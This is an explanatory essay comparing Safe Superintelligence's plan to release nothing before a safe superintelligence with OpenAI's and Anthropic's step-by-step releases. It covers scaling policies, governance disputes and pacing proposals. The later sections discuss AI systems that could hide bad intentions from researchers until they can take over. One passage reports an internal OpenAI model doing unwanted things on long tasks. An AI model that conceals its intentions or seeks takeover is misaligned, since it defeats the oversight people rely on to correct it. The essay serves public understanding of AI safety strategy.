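# Safe Superintelligence's "straight shot" versus iterative deployment of AI

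## What did Safe Superintelligence promise, and why?

Companies that build advanced AI disagree about whether to release weaker systems on the way to very powerful ones. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024, promised to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic release increasingly capable models and argue that this makes the arrival of powerful AI safer.

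A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person. SSI calls its plan a "straight shot", meaning that it intends to build a safe superintelligence without selling or releasing weaker systems on the way. The alternative, iterative deployment, is to release increasingly capable systems and use the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time.

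The disagreement is about whether to release models before superintelligence. A straight-shot lab will presumably still train many weaker models, because nobody knows how to reach superintelligence in one training run, but it doesn't release them.

### The Superalignment team

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and was an early advocate of scaling (making AI more capable by training larger models on more data), according to Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024). In July 2023 he and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team called Superalignment. Its goal was to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, for superintelligence within four years.

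In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to steer models today. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody can reliably do that for a system much smarter than they are, so Sutskever and Leike expected the method to fail for superintelligence, where failure could mean human extinction. They proposed to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems in steps. They chose superintelligence, a harder target than AGI, because they did not know how fast the technology would move.

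OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

### Studying a superintelligence before there is one

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Leike and Sutskever co-wrote. It uses an analogy to study the control of superintelligence experimentally before any superintelligence exists. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large model stands in for the superintelligence. The experimenter measures how much of the large model's ability comes through when the small model is its only teacher.

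For each task they first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with plenty of mistakes. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained the same large model on correct answers, to see what it could do with a perfect teacher. From the three scores they computed the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

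Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. Then the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pre-trained. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data. The largest model had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It recovered nearly 80% after the researchers added a term to the training objective that favoured the large model's own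 confident predictions, even where these contradicted the labels.

Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors gave a PGR close to zero. On the third task, reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer), the large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is discouraging because developers actually use reward modelling to align chatbots, while the other two tasks are stand-ins.

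In a variation relevant to the straight shot, the researchers worked in stages, with a small model labelling data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next, and so on. On chess, several small steps clearly beat one big one. In early trials, the method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Where it helps, it is a reason to build intermediate models but not to release them, since every model in the chain can stay inside the lab.

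Burns and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their analogy. A future model will have learned a great deal about how humans behave, so human errors may be easier for it to copy than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. Today's large models have also been pre-trained on human-level answers to many of these tasks, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Later theoretical work, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. Burns and colleagues could also check every result against known correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that only a superintelligence can do.

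### The break with OpenAI

By the time the paper came out, Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the company's board, which included him, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Associated Press's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* described the turmoil that followed as a fight over whether OpenAI's leaders were putting business ahead of safety. But Sutskever's later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is mostly about whether anyone could trust Altman.

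In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had thought Altman should be dismissed. One item in the memo did concern safety and products. It accused Altman of misleading Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever conceded that he had heard this only from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This looks like the same episode, now described first-hand, though still by only one witness.

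Sutskever testified at the trial that month that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit a week later (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Altman's removal lasted only days. OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at OpenAI.

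*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said that it never got close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not comment. Five said the problem grew worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost the one member with the standing to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. One source said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or a small amount for three years and most of it in the fourth.

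Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In a fuller text of the thread, reproduced in the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, he also said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, that OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and that he doubted it was on course to do so. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded that safety needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theory about future models towards testing the models then in development.

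Sutskever never presented SSI as a response to Leike's complaint, though the writer and investor Malik (2024) thought that it seemed to correct some of OpenAI's sins, "if you read between the lines". Sutskever's farewell post, reproduced in Hetzner's (2024) *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Asked under oath why he left, he said that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and that SSI was for a new and different kind of research. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* notes that he declined to elaborate. Leike, who did make the complaint, went to Anthropic, as Quartz reported. Anthropic sells products, so bad experiences with product pressure do not lead everyone to the straight shot.

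### The founding statement

The best evidence of what Sutskever wanted is the statement of about two hundred words that he, Gross and Levy published on Safe Superintelligence's website on 19 June 2024. Most of its sentences make a separate commitment.

The company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", which the founders call their mission, name and entire product roadmap. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg that day that the first product would be the safe superintelligence, and that the company would do nothing else until then.

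SSI promised to advance safety and capabilities "in tandem", treating both as technical problems that engineering and scientific breakthroughs would solve. This is narrower than the Superalignment announcement a year earlier, in which Sutskever and Leike wrote that managing the risks would also take new institutions for governance. The SSI statement doesn't mention institutions.

The founders also plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". The safety condition is the only limit on speed in that plan, and it is meaningful only if the company can measure its progress on safety and compare it with how capable its systems have become. The condition implies that if safety research stalls, capabilities work should stall too, but the founders did not say so, and they named no one with the power to enforce it.

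"This way," they go on, "we can scale in peace." They expect to do so by having no "management overhead or product cycles", and a business model that insulates safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". A product cycle is the round of launches, fixes and customer support that a company with users has to keep up, and it takes up staff time and chips. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would avoid being stuck in a "competitive rat race", in the longer version of the quotation that Malik gives. These statements mix two kinds of pressure. A lab without customers avoids the pressure of serving them, but it still faces race dynamics, the pressure to move faster or take less care because rivals may get ahead, since a rival can still reach superintelligence first.

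The promise also covers only "short-term" commercial pressures. Hetzner pointed out at the time that the founders had not explained how they would pay their bills or earn a return for investors, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI then did. Investors have since put billions of dollars into SSI and presumably expect the money back eventually.

Sutskever told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for content moderation, which deals with problems such as a chatbot insulting someone. Nuclear safety means preventing rare, irreversible accidents by designing against them before the reactor starts up.

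### The argument and what it leaves open

The founders never set out their case as an argument. Put together from the statement and the interview, it seems to need six premises:

1. Superintelligence is close enough for a small team to reach it through research breakthroughs.
2. Making it safe is a technical problem that a lab can solve on its own premises, before release.
3. Selling products draws people and chips away from that problem and creates pressure to launch early.
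4. Whatever a lab would learn from releasing weaker systems is worth less than that cost.
5. Investors will pay for years of research without revenue, and the lab will keep up with its rivals.
6. The lab will recognise a safe system when it has one, and will hold back any system that falls short.

If all six premises hold, the straight shot follows, but the support for them is uneven. The Superalignment story is real evidence that products hinder safety work, though it is one company's history and rests largely on anonymous sources. The weak-to-strong experiment gives some hope that a lab can make progress on control without releasing anything, but its reward-modelling result shows how much progress was still needed. The founders offered no argument for the premise that releases have little value, which is the one OpenAI and Anthropic reject.

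The founders gave the least detail about the last premise. They described no test that a system would have to pass to count as safe, and no level of confidence that would be enough. Sutskever had been more specific before, in a footnote to the Superalignment announcement, where he and Leike wrote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That standard is vague, but it lets outsiders judge whether it has been met. The SSI statement includes no such standard, so by default the people who built the system would judge its safety while their investors wait for it. This makes the nuclear comparison awkward, because a reactor is normally licensed by a regulator, not by its operator.

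A "product" is something that other people use, but the founders also did not say who would get to use a superintelligence, whether SSI would sell access to it or only to its results, or whether access would come all at once. If SSI let in a few users first, watched what happened, and then widened access, that would be iterative deployment, except that the first system the public met would already be a superintelligence. Sutskever returned to this problem in November 2025, saying he had begun to give more weight to releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

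## Why do OpenAI and Anthropic release their models step by step?

OpenAI and Anthropic give different reasons for releasing weaker models on the way to stronger ones. OpenAI argues that release itself makes AI safer, because the company learns from how people use each model and the public gets time to adjust. Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company should be among the leading developers, where it can study the most capable models, pay for them by selling access, and influence rivals and lawmakers. On that view, a release could be worthwhile even if Anthropic learned nothing from it.

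### OpenAI's case

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February, the company published only a smaller version because it feared that people would use large models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

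By February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, gradual release had become OpenAI's general policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that deploying weaker systems reduces the number of situations in which a developer has only one chance to get things right. It also said it would act as if the risks were existential, and would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. The harms it had in mind were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and a faster and less safe race.

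OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, contains the fullest version of the argument, which includes several claims that can be true or false independently.

One reason is that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a lab. OpenAI doesn't expect theory to predict every alignment problem, so it tests models before and after release and uses the results to design the next safeguards. This argument is most convincing for misuse, since no lab can imitate millions of users, some of them malicious, but it is less convincing for controlling a much more capable system. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

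Releasing models step by step also gives society time to adapt, even if the developer learns nothing from the releases. If people get somewhat better systems every few months, they can find out what AI is good and bad at and adjust. A lab that keeps its models to itself adds to the capability overhang, the gap between what AI can already do and what the public has seen or adapted to.

OpenAI also changed its mind about the path to AGI. It used to picture a sudden moment when AI systems went from toy problems to changing the world, and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Much of the case for learning from releases depends on this gradual path, because one system's failures help predict the next one's when the two are similar. The lessons may not carry over if there is a sudden jump, and OpenAI accepts that a lab could then only practise for that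 moment. But a lab can also develop its systems gradually without releasing any of them.

OpenAI allowed for exceptions to step-by-step release. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. SSI's founders also left that last option open.

### The dispute over GPT-2

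In the 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of how developers used to treat weak systems with "outsized caution" because they expected a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, liked most of the statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. He had worked on the release and argued that publishing GPT-2 gradually was already iterative deployment.

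Brundage seems to be right about the procedure. OpenAI released a small model, watched what happened and then released a bigger one. The company can still argue that GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than it had feared, but that is a judgement in hindsight. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. A company that remembers its past caution as a mistake may hold back its next model only if someone can show imminent danger, and he thought this attitude was dangerous for advanced AI.

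OpenAI appears to have edited the passage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted it as saying that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, but the version now on OpenAI's site has the more accurate "initially didn't release". It is unclear whether OpenAI made the change in response to Brundage.

### Anthropic's case

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and was not confident that this would go well. It argued that the worst safety problems may appear only in very capable models and that some safety techniques work only on large ones, so a lab far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems.

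This is an argument for building frontier models, and Anthropic at first acted on it without releasing one. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field by showing what was possible. By March 2023 it had begun to offer Claude to customers, on the ground that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Even so, the episode showed that a lab can do safety research on a frontier model without releasing it, at least as long as it can afford to train the next one.

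Product sales help pay for the next model. Frontier models are expensive, and Anthropic funds them with sales and with money from investors who expect sales, while SSI relies on investors alone.

The last part of the case is influence over other companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

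The best outside evidence for this influence concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic with publishing the first framework of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic could have achieved without products. A small research group could have published the same policy, but rivals would probably have paid less attention to it.

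Amodei's case also assumes that a careful company can build powerful AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

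Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises to keep at least its present protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for such models but doesn't guarantee it.

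Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that explains why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also publish an analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. Outside experts review some of the reports but have no veto.

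Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It commits to delays in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several labs are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

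The threshold for AI research includes progress at twice the pace otherwise expected, if automation is a plausible cause. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

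### One release cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of learning from gradual deployment. OpenAI let a limited group inside the company use a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

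OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience is good evidence for proceeding in small steps and not trusting tests alone. But OpenAI learned this from its own staff, before any customer was involved, so SSI could run the same cycle without breaking its promise.

Claude 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is an example of a wider release. Anthropic tested the model, published its assessment, and offered the model in two forms. The general public got Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. After release, the policy requires Anthropic to keep looking for ways around its safeguards and to report on the model's risks, and what it finds can go into the next set of protections.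 Outside users contribute something that staff can't, because some of them are seriously trying to misuse the model.

### What changed in 2026

Both companies have moved some way towards keeping their best models to themselves, and the US government has begun to seek access to the strongest models before their public release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that investors don't always react badly to delay, though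 it is only one case and Anthropic already had products on sale.

A model can be dangerous even if it is never released. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use within the company than through use by outsiders. It therefore also reviews models before internal use. This matters for SSI because, under its plan, staff would still work with the model even without customers.

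In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that risk prevention needed time to catch up. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the labs, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.

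OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure the pace on 22 November. The measure is pre-training loss, or how badly a model predicts text before its later training:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(each word, given the words before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and N is the number of words. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e^loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits on such measures and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026),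 he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety standards were more urgent.

A limit on computing power would be simpler, but it might miss many models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

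In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up. These limits would apply to what a lab trains, whether or not it releases anything, so SSI could adopt them too.

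Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. His charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked advance on Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because labs could game it and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A lab that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

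## Which path is safer?

Much of this dispute is about whether lessons from weaker AI will still apply to an AI that could overpower its makers. The rest is about what one lab can achieve by withholding its models while rivals keep releasing theirs.

### Learning from failure

In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with SSI's co-founder, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he couldn't think of any other field of engineering where people had made something safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system have become much harder to find. Patel said this was because people used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them. He did not see why superintelligence would be different.

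Investigators can study a plane crash because they weren't on the plane, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to correct the failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence would by default cause human extinction. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before And After*, divides AI development into the time before any AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Developers can learn from failed tests only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

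Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak AI to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as the pretend dictator of your town before making him the real dictator of your country. Bob may behave well because people can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army. A weak AI may likewise behave well only because it has no realistic chance of taking over.

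A lab could try to simulate such a chance. But to know whether the AI would think the same way in the simulation as in reality, the lab would need a theory of how the AI thinks. It could not fully test that theory until the real chance came. The AI would probably also change a lot on its way to superintelligence, so the lab would need a theory of those changes too.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, doubts there will be a sharp line between before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he points out that AI has so far improved continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times. In the comments, Barak retells the story with many Bobs, each more capable than the last, who start as interns and work their way up to mayor and beyond. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide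 their intentions perfectly while making mistakes in other work. Barak thinks people would much more likely see increasingly large failures first.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), also expects smaller failures to be useful, since developers might, for example, catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from that. He notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations with lower stakes. But he recognises the worry that, for AI, no safe situation may be similar enough.

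A commenter on Barak's post made the disagreement more precise. Suppose that AIs above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide bad intentions, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only the AIs below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they studied would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding. Gradual progress doesn't solve this problem by itself, but the problem is easier if Y comes soon after X, or if researchers learn to detect hidden intentions while models are still clumsy. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes an objection that gives some reason for hope, which is that AIs may begin to deceive people before they are good at it.

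People could also see the warnings and fail to act on them. Barak accepts that developers might explain away one failure after another and so miss every one of their many chances. Another commenter thought this was already happening because companies were patching individual failures without fixing the underlying problem.

Barak seems right that experience with weaker systems is valuable, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that it can't fully test the last step to superintelligence. But their objection doesn't favour the straight shot, because SSI would also have to get its first superintelligence right, and with less experience of how people use and abuse AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone should try to build one.

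One of Barak's concessions does support SSI's case. He expects lessons to carry over because he expects future systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones. He says he could be wrong if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, though it would then probably be further away. Sutskever believes that something fundamental is missing from today's models and that SSI is working on something different. If he is right, releasing a conventional chatbot would teach SSI little about the system it hopes to build.

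### Adaptation and overhang

Patel also argued that gradual access would spread out the impact of superintelligence and help people prepare. The worry behind this argument is a capability overhang. How much a secretive lab adds to the problem depends on what everyone else is doing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people can adapt to 10 points of AI progress a year, but only once they can use the systems. When a lab releases a model, the gap people face is the model's score minus the points they have already adapted to.

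| What the labs do | Largest gap people face |
|---|---|
| Release five models, each 10 points better than the last, one a year | 10 points |
| Release nothing for years, then a 50-point model | 50 points |
| Rivals release a 10-point improvement each year up to 40; a year later a secretive lab releases a 50-point model | 10 points |
| The same, but the secretive lab's model scores 70 | 30 points |
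| Release five models, each 10 points better than the last, three months apart | 40 points |

The straight shot looks very unsafe if nobody else releases anything. If rivals keep releasing models, the public adapts to those, and a secretive lab's release is a shock only to the extent that the lab is ahead of them. SSI's secrecy therefore does little harm if SSI is level with its rivals or behind them, and matters most if SSI succeeds and gets far ahead.

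The last row illustrates an objection to OpenAI, which is that small steps are not much use if they come too quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one AI, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned all they could, and then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. In Alexander's view, nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

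Real adaptation doesn't happen at a fixed number of points a year. People can get used to AI writing students' essays, but not to AI helping someone make a biological weapon. In his commentary on the Sutskever interview, Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more general problem with showing people powerful AI and letting them react. He called this muddling through, and warned that by the time people had seen the AI, they might have lost most of their ability to steer what happened next.

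A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up while AI development is held back and allows a sudden jump when development resumes. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI used this idea to argue that it may be safer for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. Alexander reconstructed the reasoning with two imaginary AIs, with IQs of 200 and 1000. Researchers would like a long time with the first before anyone builds the second. If they have already found the best algorithms, further progress requires bigger computers, which take time to buy and are hard to hide. If they have missed easy improvements, the first AI might find them and improve very quickly on the computers it already has.

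Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, made a similar argument in defence of that work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that holding back useful techniques would make people underestimate AI for longer and then face more abrupt change. He also thought it would be much better if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If spending stays low for years, developers have more room to increase it suddenly. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he valued time gained early less than time gained late.

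Alexander was sceptical. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation arrived. One told him that the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

OpenAI's pursuit of more chips also weakens its case for advancing now while computing power is still scarce, because the company is working to end that scarcity. Releasing products adds to the problem, since customers pay for data centres, and a company could later use many of the same chips for training. OpenAI could reply that big data centres are visible, so governments would get some notice of a jump in AI capabilities.

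None of this counts against SSI in particular. A compute overhang builds up when labs stop developing AI, whereas SSI is holding back only its releases and intends to develop AI as fast as it safely can.

### Race dynamics

OpenAI and Anthropic can answer Alexander's complaint about speed by pointing to their rivals, an argument he also set out. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can use that lead to slow down now, when researchers can study only weak models, or just before dangerous systems appear, when two extra years would be much more useful. On this argument, they should keep going at full speed for now.

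The plan fails if the lead disappears before anyone can use it, and Alexander thought this usually happened. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. Soon after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, much smaller organisations released Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He thought this had moved everyone forward together and left less time for safety research. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected they had overreacted.

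ChatGPT is the most important case. Microsoft released a rival chatbot within about three months, and a month later Anthropic began offering customers Claude, which it had been keeping private. The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT led other companies to release their chatbots sooner, but we can't tell from it how much sooner.

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate this in the discussion below Christiano's post. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion and that ChatGPT was responsible for about $10 billion of it. Christiano first called the estimate unreasonable, but was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment.

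They still disagreed about the effect on timing. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. He argued that the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go disproportionately towards AGI, and he worried even more that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI labs, were now racing each other.

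These are informal guesses from early 2023, and Christiano had helped develop the training method that Habryka partly blamed. Another commenter thought the investment figures were far too high. Someone else pointed out that sudden breakthroughs might frighten the public into supporting regulation, which would slow the race. Still, Habryka and Christiano, who disagreed sharply about ChatGPT, both expected its effect to be a matter of weeks or months. Its effect on the number of competitors may have been more important, but neither of them estimated it.

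It is unclear whether SSI avoids this charge. It gives rivals no product to copy and no customers to compete for. It also doesn't show them which ideas work, so if it ever gets ahead, it may keep its lead longer than OpenAI did. But SSI opened its founding statement by announcing that superintelligence was "within reach", and a rival that believes this has a reason to hurry. In the forum discussion *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup*, a commenter raised the possibility that other labs would become more paranoid about SSI being ahead. Without a product to test, those labs have to guess at SSI's progress.

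SSI has probably intensified the race between AI labs much less than ChatGPT did, though that could change quickly if rumours of a breakthrough got out. A lead also helps safety only if the lab is willing to give up some of it to work on safety, and SSI plans to advance "as fast as possible" as long as safety stays ahead. Outsiders would have no way of knowing whether safety was ahead.

### Secrecy and power

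Users and academics can find faults in a public model even if the company hides its training methods. SSI gives them nothing to examine. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* criticizes Sutskever for predicting human-like learning systems within five to twenty years without offering evidence or engineering principles that anyone could assess. When Patel asked him how machines might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but circumstances made them hard to discuss.

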